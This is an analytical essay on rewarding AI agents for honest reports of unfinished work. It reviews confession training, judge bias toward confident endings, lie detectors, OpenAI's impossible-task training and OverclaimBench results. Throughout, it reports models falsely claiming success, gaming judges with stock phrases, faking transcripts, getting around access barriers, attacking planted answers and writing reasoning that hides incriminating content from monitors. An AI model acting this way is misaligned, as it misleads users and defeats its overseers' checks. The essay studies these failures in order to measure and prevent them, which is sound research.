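The argument that honesty is the easiest course depends on misbehaviour being easy to detect. A critic of confessions described a subtler case, in which a judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing that a model has tampered with a measurement. If the model explains the tampering, there is a 5% chance that the judge won't understand and will mark the confession as inaccurate. Hiding the tampering and confessing some trivial faults then succeeds 99.9% of the time, while honesty succeeds 95% of the time. A large bonus for the most serious fault that a model accurately confesses would restore the incentive to be honest, provided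 the judge usually understands the explanation. OpenAI's researchers say they are exploring heavier penalties for leaving out tampering and more computing power for the judge.

A small independent replication supports part of the case for confessions. In it, Qwen3-8B trained for 100 steps on the word-count task, with a 4-billion-parameter model as the weak judge of its answers. On 64 new texts at each checkpoint, Qwen3-8B met all the word counts only 3% to 10% of the time and kept writing false counts in brackets in more than 80% of cases. Its confessions became more honest, even when the prompt added pressure to look successful. But when the prompt ordered it to claim full compliance, it confessed to only about 3% of its failures.

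The replication differs from OpenAI's experiment in two ways. First, the prompt told the model to write the word counts in brackets, because the hack never appeared on its own. Second, a program that counted the words rewarded the confessions, so the replication doesn't show that models learn to confess honestly when the judge of the confession is weak. Telling untrained models to number every word before confessing removed most of the wrong confessions. These models were mostly failing to check their work, which again makes it hard to tell honesty from diligence.

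The danger of a judge's mistakes depends more on whether the model can predict them than on how many there are. Suppose the judge of the export agent's report misjudges one report in five at random. An honest report earns 0.8 on average and a false one 0.2, so the model still does better by being honest. Now suppose the judge also accepts every message containing the phrase "verified on the server". A false report with that phrase earns 1, while an honest report without it still earns 0.8 on average. Because this error is consistent, training will teach the model to exploit it.

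*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the same point formally. An agent may still do best by answering honestly if developers' mistakes in evaluating answers are noisy, but it may have an incentive to exploit those mistakes if it learns to model what causes them.

### Judges prefer confident endings

Judge models are consistently biased towards confident reports. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 runs of customer-service agents on tau2-bench, a benchmark that checks the final state of a database. Of the 1,730 failed runs, 616 ended with the agent falsely claiming success, such as by reporting a refund it never issued, and 753 ended with an honest admission or a handover to a human.

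Five judge models then had to tell false successes from real ones under several prompts. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a judge finds a random false success more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best result, 0.64, came from a prompt that left out the agent's closing message. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help.

The comparison between false successes and honest failures matters more for training. In 70% to 82% of pairs with one of each, the judges rated the honest agent as more likely to have failed, although both had failed. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges scored runs with confident closing language 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completion than runs with honest endings. If these scores were used as rewards, training would favour false claims of success over admissions of failure.

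The judges, five models from 2024 and 2025, were asked whether the task was complete, not whether the message was accurate. A newer judge asked about accuracy would probably do better. But a trainer scoring the work and the report together would naturally ask whether the task was complete.

A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. If people could review only 10% of the runs, it would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But it still relies on the agent's wording, and rewriting honest endings in a confident style flipped both its verdicts and the judges' in about 20% to 25% of cases.

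Advani also looked at AppWorld, where agents record "success" or "fail" in a database field when they stop. Agent designs that sometimes recorded "fail" still recorded "success" in 75.8% of their failed runs that had a record. Two other designs always recorded "success". A field for the report helps an agent to be honest, but the agent also has to be rewarded for the right entry.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports a case in which training exploited this bias. The model was a simulator that predicts what a tool or website would return after an agent's action. A judge model scored each prediction on five criteria, including factual accuracy and realism. The simulator learned to raise its scores by inserting phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and repeating key terms from the judge's instructions, neither of which made its predictions more accurate.

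The developers made three changes. A tenth of the reward came from a program that marked some predictions right or wrong. The judge had to compare predictable content word for word, so praise in those places earned nothing. The judge also saw only the prediction, not the simulator's reasoning. All three changes could carry over to agents' reports. For the export task, a program could check whether the files are on the partner's server before any judge reads the message.

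Bias towards particular words can also appear without reinforcement learning. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic prompt optimiser exploited the heavy weight a judge gave to certain keywords by adding a standard preamble full of them to every explanation. The judge had agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 cases used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54. A trainer who validates a judge of reports on a small sample could easily overestimate its agreement with human labels in the same way.

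### Checking one claim at a time

A judge that compares each claim with the record of the work is less likely to be swayed by tone. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* introduces FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to make this comparison. It extracts the checkable claims from a report, searches the record for evidence on each, and returns a verdict with the evidence and a reason. A list of common errors guides the search, such as claims that go beyond what a test covered or credit a result to the wrong version. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

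They tested both on 2,356 claims from 409 real reports:

| | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims that it caught | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Alarms that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Macro-F1 gives a detector one score for faithful claims and one for unfaithful claims, each counting both missed claims and false alarms, and averages the two. The gain of about 13 points comes from the method, since the underlying model is the same, but the researchers can't say how much of it is due to the list of errors. Some of FaithDetector's false alarms were pedantic. For example, it objected to a claim that an installation command had created a certain file because the agent hadn't looked at the file afterwards, although the command normally creates it. An agent trained on such verdicts might run needless checks or hedge safe claims.

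The judge needs to do even less when a program can establish the facts. In OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues gave the judge only the agent's written report and the program's list of opened and unopened files, not the transcript. An export task could work the same way. A program would check which of the five parts are done, and a judge would read how the message describes each one.

### Training against the detector

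FaithDetector misses about 13 unfaithful claims in 100 before any model has trained against it. Its makers warn that optimising against an imperfect detector may teach agents to evade it. Two experiments with other detectors had quite different results.

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) used a lie detector that reads a model's internal activations. The researchers could raise the share of lies it caught from 35% to 99.8% by accepting more false alarms, up to 25%, but adversarial wording could still fool it. Whether training on the detector's output produced an honest model or an evasive one depended on how many lies the detector caught and on the training method. *Avoiding AI Deception*, a summary of the work, explains that GRPO is riskier than DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, because GRPO gives the model direct feedback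 that undetected lies earn the most reward. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model helped keep it honest.

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had more success with a detector of cheating in code, such as deleting a failing test. The detector also reads the internal states of the model, here Qwen3-8B, as the model writes. With this detector as a strong penalty in GRPO, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%. The model still produced honest, correct solutions, and the detector stayed accurate as the model changed.

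Jiang and colleagues trained the detector to recognise attempts to cheat, whether or not they fooled the grader, and this choice probably matters for reports too. Detectors trained only on successful cheating were good at spotting it but often very poor at spotting attempts in general. A report score should likewise treat "the upload is complete" as false even when the fake upload failed its check and earned nothing. But the encouraging result comes from one small model and one kind of programming task, and a deleted test is easier to recognise than a misleading sentence.

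A trainer can at least watch for evasion by running a second, stronger checker whose results don't affect the reward. OpenAI could see its model fooling the weak judge on word counts only because a better evaluator was measuring the same answers. If the export agent's report score keeps rising while the second checker finds as many false claims as before, the agent is learning to make false claims that the first checker misses.

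## Results from training models on tasks they cannot finish

Training a model against a detector that misses some false reports can teach the model to make the kinds it misses. OpenAI avoided much of this problem when it trained GPT-5, released in August 2025. It gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely infeasible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Because OpenAI had built the obstacles, it knew which reports of success had to be false. The results also come from a large commercial model, whereas most training experiments on reward design use small open ones.

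### How the tasks worked

OpenAI chose three settings in which its earlier reasoning models had been especially deceptive:

- In coding tasks, the agent faced an obstacle it could not remove, such as missing network access, missing hardware, or a task too large for the model to solve.
- In tasks that required a tool, such as a web browser, OpenAI disabled the tool or made it return error codes. Earlier models had invented information when a tool was unreliable.
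- In underspecified requests, OpenAI removed something important, such as the image that the user was asking about. Earlier models had made up answers or claimed to have solved the task.

Suppose an engineer takes a working version of the export task and deletes the partner's password. No rollout can now legitimately upload the files, so a message that reports a successful upload is false, however convincing the agent's log looks. Because the status of the upload requirement is known in advance, the grader only has to check how the final message describes it, without working out from the transcript what happened. The undetected-fake rate $q$ should therefore be close to zero for that requirement, although a judge model could still misread a vague message.

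Knowing the truth in advance is more valuable if agents tamper with their own records, because a faked log entry doesn't change the trainer's knowledge that the password is missing. In a 2026 incident that Smyth and colleagues describe, OpenAI agents that were meant to run in isolation hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game a cybersecurity benchmark. Some expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tested ways to falsify them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

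Training on impossible tasks only works if the tasks really are impossible. A few of the "impossible" tasks that Cheng and colleagues generated could still be done by another method, and the grader would penalize an agent that found it and truthfully reported success. Tasks that are "too large" are the least certain to be impossible, since a better model may be able to finish them.

The agent can also do different amounts of useful work in the three settings. Without the right hardware, it can still write the code and report that the code hasn't been tested on the device. With a broken search tool, it can sometimes answer from memory and say so. Without the image, it can do little except ask for it. OpenAI doesn't give separate results for tasks with some achievable parts and tasks with none.

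### GPT-5 compared with o3

OpenAI then tested the reasoning version of GPT-5 against o3, its previous frontier reasoning model. In the first three rows of this table, a failure is a deceptive response. In the last row, a failure is answering an AbstentionBench question that the model should have declined because the question is ill-posed, underspecified or has no answer.

| Test | o3 failures | GPT-5 failures | Relative reduction |
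|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% | 64% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% | 82% |
| Questions about charts, with the images removed | 87% | 9% | 90% |
| AbstentionBench | 56% | 47% | 16% |

These are large improvements on blocked tasks. OpenAI also grouped the coding tasks by type of obstacle and found less deception for 10 of the 11 types. But GPT-5 still misled the user in about one in six blocked coding tasks, even after training on tasks of this kind.

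The first three tests closely resemble the training settings, and the improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, which resembles them least. The SimpleQA results in the same system card also suggest limited transfer. On this set of short factual questions, GPT-5 without web access answered 55% correctly and 40% wrongly and declined about 5%, while o3 answered 54% correctly and 46% wrongly and declined almost none. GPT-5 still answered wrongly, rather than declining, on about eight in nine of the questions it didn't get right. The change was much larger for the smaller GPT-5 model, which answered 26% wrongly, compared with 75% for its predecessor, o4-mini, and was only two points less accurate. OpenAI doesn't say how much the infeasible tasks contributed to either result.

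OpenAI also looked for deception in ordinary use. It used a monitor, a model that reads another model's written reasoning, to check a large set of conversations representative of real ones. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and about 2.1% of those from a near-final version of GPT-5. On an internal test set, about 81% of its flags were correct, and it caught about 84% of the deceptive conversations.

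The share of correct flags falls when deception is rarer. Test sets often contain a larger share of deceptive conversations than real traffic does. If this one did, fewer than 81% of the flags in real traffic would be correct, so the two rates may be too high. But if false alarms were equally common for both models, they would make GPT-5's relative improvement look smaller than it was.

A monitor that reads reasoning would also flag fewer responses from a model whose reasoning reveals less. Less revealing reasoning probably doesn't explain the drop, because OpenAI found in April 2026 that GPT-5's reasoning was, on average, easier to monitor than o3's.

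GPT-5 did worse than o3 in one category of deception in real traffic. It sometimes decided not to cite sources although its system prompt required citations, and in many of these cases there were no relevant sources to cite. In those cases the task is only partly achievable, because the model can write the answer but can't meet the citation requirement. It should tell the user that it found nothing to cite.

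### What the comparison leaves open

GPT-5 and o3 differ in much more than the infeasible tasks. For example, OpenAI also trained GPT-5 to make fewer factual errors, and in ordinary ChatGPT conversations the share of its factual claims that contained an error was 65% smaller than o3's. Some of the drop in invented answers probably comes from that training. Isolating the effect of the infeasible tasks would require training the same model with and without them, but the system card compares only finished models.

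OpenAI also doesn't say whether it rewarded only the admission or also gave some credit for the finished parts of a task. In the export task, if only the admission earned a reward and that reward was fixed, an agent that did four parts and admitted it hadn't done the fifth would score the same as one that did nothing and admitted that.

The test results can't show which of these happened, because the deception rate depends only on what the model tells the user. An agent that gave up on every blocked task and said so would have a deception rate of zero. To rule this out, a developer could report the share of achievable requirements the agent met in the same runs.

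A model that has learned to admit failure may also do so when it could have succeeded, as the *Abstain-R1* model often did when nothing penalised false admissions. OpenAI doesn't say how often GPT-5 wrongly admits failure on coding or browsing tasks without an obstacle. GPT-5's SimpleQA results suggest that it didn't become generally reluctant to answer, but SimpleQA's questions are short, so the results are weak evidence about long tasks.

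### GPT-5.6 on long tasks with no obstacle

The file-review tests in OverclaimBench show how later OpenAI models report gaps that nobody planted. The agents could have opened every file, and a program recorded whether they did. Smyth and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models, released after OpenAI had introduced the infeasible-task training, with 100 runs each:

| Model | Incomplete runs | Gap admitted | Gap omitted | Complete review claimed | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
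|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 94.9% |
| All three | 219 | 14 | 99 | 106 | 93.6% |
| The nine other models | 555 | 138 | 114 | 303 | 75.1% |

The GPT-5.6 models disclosed that their review was incomplete in only 14 of 219 incomplete runs. They explicitly claimed a complete review in 48.4% of these runs, less often than the other models did (54.6%), but much more often failed to mention that it was incomplete. Whether the researchers required or prohibited subagents, the GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in nearly all incomplete runs.

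The training may still have made a difference. Smyth and colleagues didn't test o3 or GPT-5, so these figures can't show what the rate would have been without it. The 93.6% counts only runs in which the agent had left files unopened, so it can't be compared directly with GPT-5's 17%. As a share of all 300 GPT-5.6 runs, the figure is 68%. The result does show that a developer can reward honest admissions on blocked tasks and later release models that rarely admit gaps in their work on long ones.

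One possible reason is that a planted obstacle leaves a clear sign, such as an error code or a missing image. A model could learn to report such signs without learning to compare its final message with what it did, and that would be enough to do well on blocked coding, broken tools and missing images. In a file review, the gap appears because the agent stops opening files, which produces no error message.

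Smyth and colleagues also found that agents falsely claimed a complete review about equally often whether they had read under a tenth of the material or almost all of it. This suggests that the claim depends little on how much the agent had read, which fits the explanation that models learn a habit of reporting success from tasks where such reports are always true.

Another possible reason is that admitting failure hurts the agent more when the task is feasible. An agent that reports a task as impossible has no better result to lose, whereas one that writes "I did not open 85 of the files" on a feasible task draws attention to a failure it could have avoided. Smyth and colleagues suggest that graders may rate a report that discloses partial coverage below one that claims full coverage, so that training penalises disclosure. They didn't test this, but it is plausible wherever a judge model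 estimates completeness from the agent's own description of its work.

They doubt that narrow training on honest admissions can solve the problem, because models are under pressure to look finished throughout the later stages of training. They cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that standard safety training removed misbehaviour from tests that resembled chat but not from agentic ones. I think this finding supports widening the training much more than giving up on it. OpenAI's method depends on knowing the truth about a requirement, which a program can also provide by logging the files an agent has opened. A trainer could therefore reward accurate reports on long feasible tasks as well as on blocked ones.

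### What developers reported in 2026

Developers now measure this behaviour themselves. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in GPT-5.6's coding traffic, and Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its system cards for the Claude 5 models. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on its subagents' claims to users without checking them. This may help explain why Claude models' incomplete reviews were more often misleading when the researchers required the models to delegate.

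OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the most detailed later results. It compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on two tests of deception, with both models set to reason for as long as they could. In coding tasks, Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as Astra, for example by reporting actions or checks it had not done. In tasks that needed a web search when no search tool was available, Sol failed to mention the missing tool about ten times as often as Astra.

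OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out the instructions its products normally include to discourage deception, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. It attributes Astra's better alignment to changes throughout training, from the choice of pre-training data to the grading in reinforcement learning. Astra also worked through many examples of how to apply the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. Because so much changed at once, these results can't show how much a reward for honest admissions contributed.

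Two other tests show what Astra does when it can't finish a task legitimately. In the first, the agent meets a barrier during office work, such as being denied access to a file, and the right response is to respect it. Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of rollouts and Astra in 19%. OpenAI wrote this test after it finished training Astra, so Astra can't have been trained on it. The situations were mostly low-stakes, but an agent that evades a barrier to complete a requirement creates a problem for the user, and a completion score would count that as a success.

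In the second test, agents attempted the hardest problems in ExploitGym, the cybersecurity benchmark behind the Hugging Face incident. In each problem, the agent must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI planted a second string in the surrounding test software, where agents could reach it more easily but were not permitted to look. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted strings in 55.4% of rollouts. Astra never did, and it solved the real problem in 1.3% of rollouts.

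This test is especially relevant to the payoff argument because honest work almost never succeeded and a shortcut was available. OpenAI had not built such training tasks, but its training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks. The absence of attacks suggests that a penalty for cheating can carry over to new situations. OpenAI cautions that two planted targets give limited evidence about other tasks. The test also doesn't show what Astra told the user when it failed, which happened in 98.7% of rollouts.

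The evidence from coding work at OpenAI is weaker. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. A judge assigned the flags by reading the model's reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information, so some of the drop could come from reasoning that reveals less. That finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so the effect on ordinary work is uncertain.

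The improvement also didn't continue smoothly. On 17 September 2026, two weeks after Astra's release, Constantin (2026) reported in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* that OpenAI had disclosed six cases of its models hiding mistakes and making up data, along with a plan for reporting future incidents. By the end of the month, OpenAI had cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not meet safety standards, according to a *New York Times* story that Moon (2026) summarised in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

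OpenAI's releases now regularly include tests of how models handle obstacles. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, both have a section called "Blocker Deception". In the October update, this section appears alongside the test with the broken search tool, in place of the coding test from the September card.

OpenAI chooses the tasks and judges for its own tests, so it helps to have outsiders examine them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (13 November 2026) describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff work at OpenAI and study how well its internal evaluations capture deception and reward hacking. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) divides the company's methods into fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits, in which testers try to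 make a model misbehave. Fixed tests with a planted obstacle have the clearest right answer, but OverclaimBench shows how much they can miss. Monitoring covers ordinary work, where nobody knows in advance which requirements the agent will leave unmet.

### A comparison that would separate the rewards

Each existing experiment covers only part of the question. Li and colleagues compared binary and graded rewards, but on solvable programming problems and without scoring reports. Liang and colleagues rewarded honest refusals, but on single questions that could not be partly completed. OpenAI trained agents on blocked tasks, but its published comparison is between whole models.

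An experiment would do better to vary graded credit and report credit independently, which gives four rewards. Comparing only a binary reward, graded credit, and graded credit plus report credit would leave out the reward that GPT-5 may have had, which credits an admission but not finished parts. The table shows the scores the four rewards give in the export task if the grader accepts 30% of faked uploads. Report credit is 0.1 for each missing part when the reward is graded, and 0.5 in total for an accurate account of everything unfinished when the reward is binary.

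| Reward in training | Honest partial delivery | Faked upload, on average | Silent partial delivery | Giving up with an accurate report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Graded | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Binary plus report credit | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Graded plus report credit | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Both rewards with report credit score honest reporting higher than faking. But with the binary reward, the agent gets the same 0.5 whether it finishes four parts or none, so any penalty on time or tokens would make giving up score higher than working. If the simple payoff model is right, both rewards should reduce false reports, but only the graded one should also keep the agent working.

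The trainer would start all four runs from the same model and build each task in two versions, with and without an obstacle. The blocked part should carry a fifth of the weight in some tasks and four fifths in others, because graded credit gives the agent a larger incentive to fake the missing part when that part carries more weight. The versions without an obstacle would show whether the agent has learned to report achievable parts as impossible.

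The grader used in training should deliberately miss some fakes. If it caught them all, a binary reward would give every rollout of a blocked task 0, and the model would learn nothing from those tasks. For each rollout, the trainer could choose at random whether to run the real check or accept the agent's log. This would hold $q$ near 0.3 throughout training, because the model can't learn to predict a random choice. A separate check that never affects the reward would record what really happened. The starting model would also have to fake the blocked part at least occasionally, or training would have no fakes to reinforce.

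For each run, the trainer would measure:

- the share of achievable requirements that the agent met
- the share of blocked requirements that it faked
- the share of unmet requirements that it reported accurately
- the share of achievable requirements that it wrongly reported as impossible
- the success rate on tasks without an obstacle

Repeating the training matters more than testing each model on many tasks. About 300 rollouts per reward are enough to detect a fall in false reports from 30% to 20% between two particular models, but two training runs with the same reward can produce different models. If false-report rates vary between such runs by about 5 percentage points (one standard deviation), the trainer needs about five runs per reward, or 20 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between rewards. This is expensive for a frontier model but should be feasible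 with an open model of about 8 billion parameters, the size that the independent replication of confessions used.

The trained models should then attempt two kinds of task that were not in training. One has new obstacles, such as a missing licence if training used only missing passwords and dead servers. The other has no obstacle but is long and tedious, like the reviews in OverclaimBench. If report credit makes agents honest about new obstacles but not about files they never opened, they have learned to recognise blocked tasks, and the training needs long feasible tasks too. If graded credit alone reduces false reports as much as graded and report credit together, a developer could leave out report credit and avoid the risk that agents learn to skip hard requirements. If a binary reward with report credit leads to honest reports but less finished work, a low deception rate like GPT-5's on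 blocked coding tasks could also come with less finished work.
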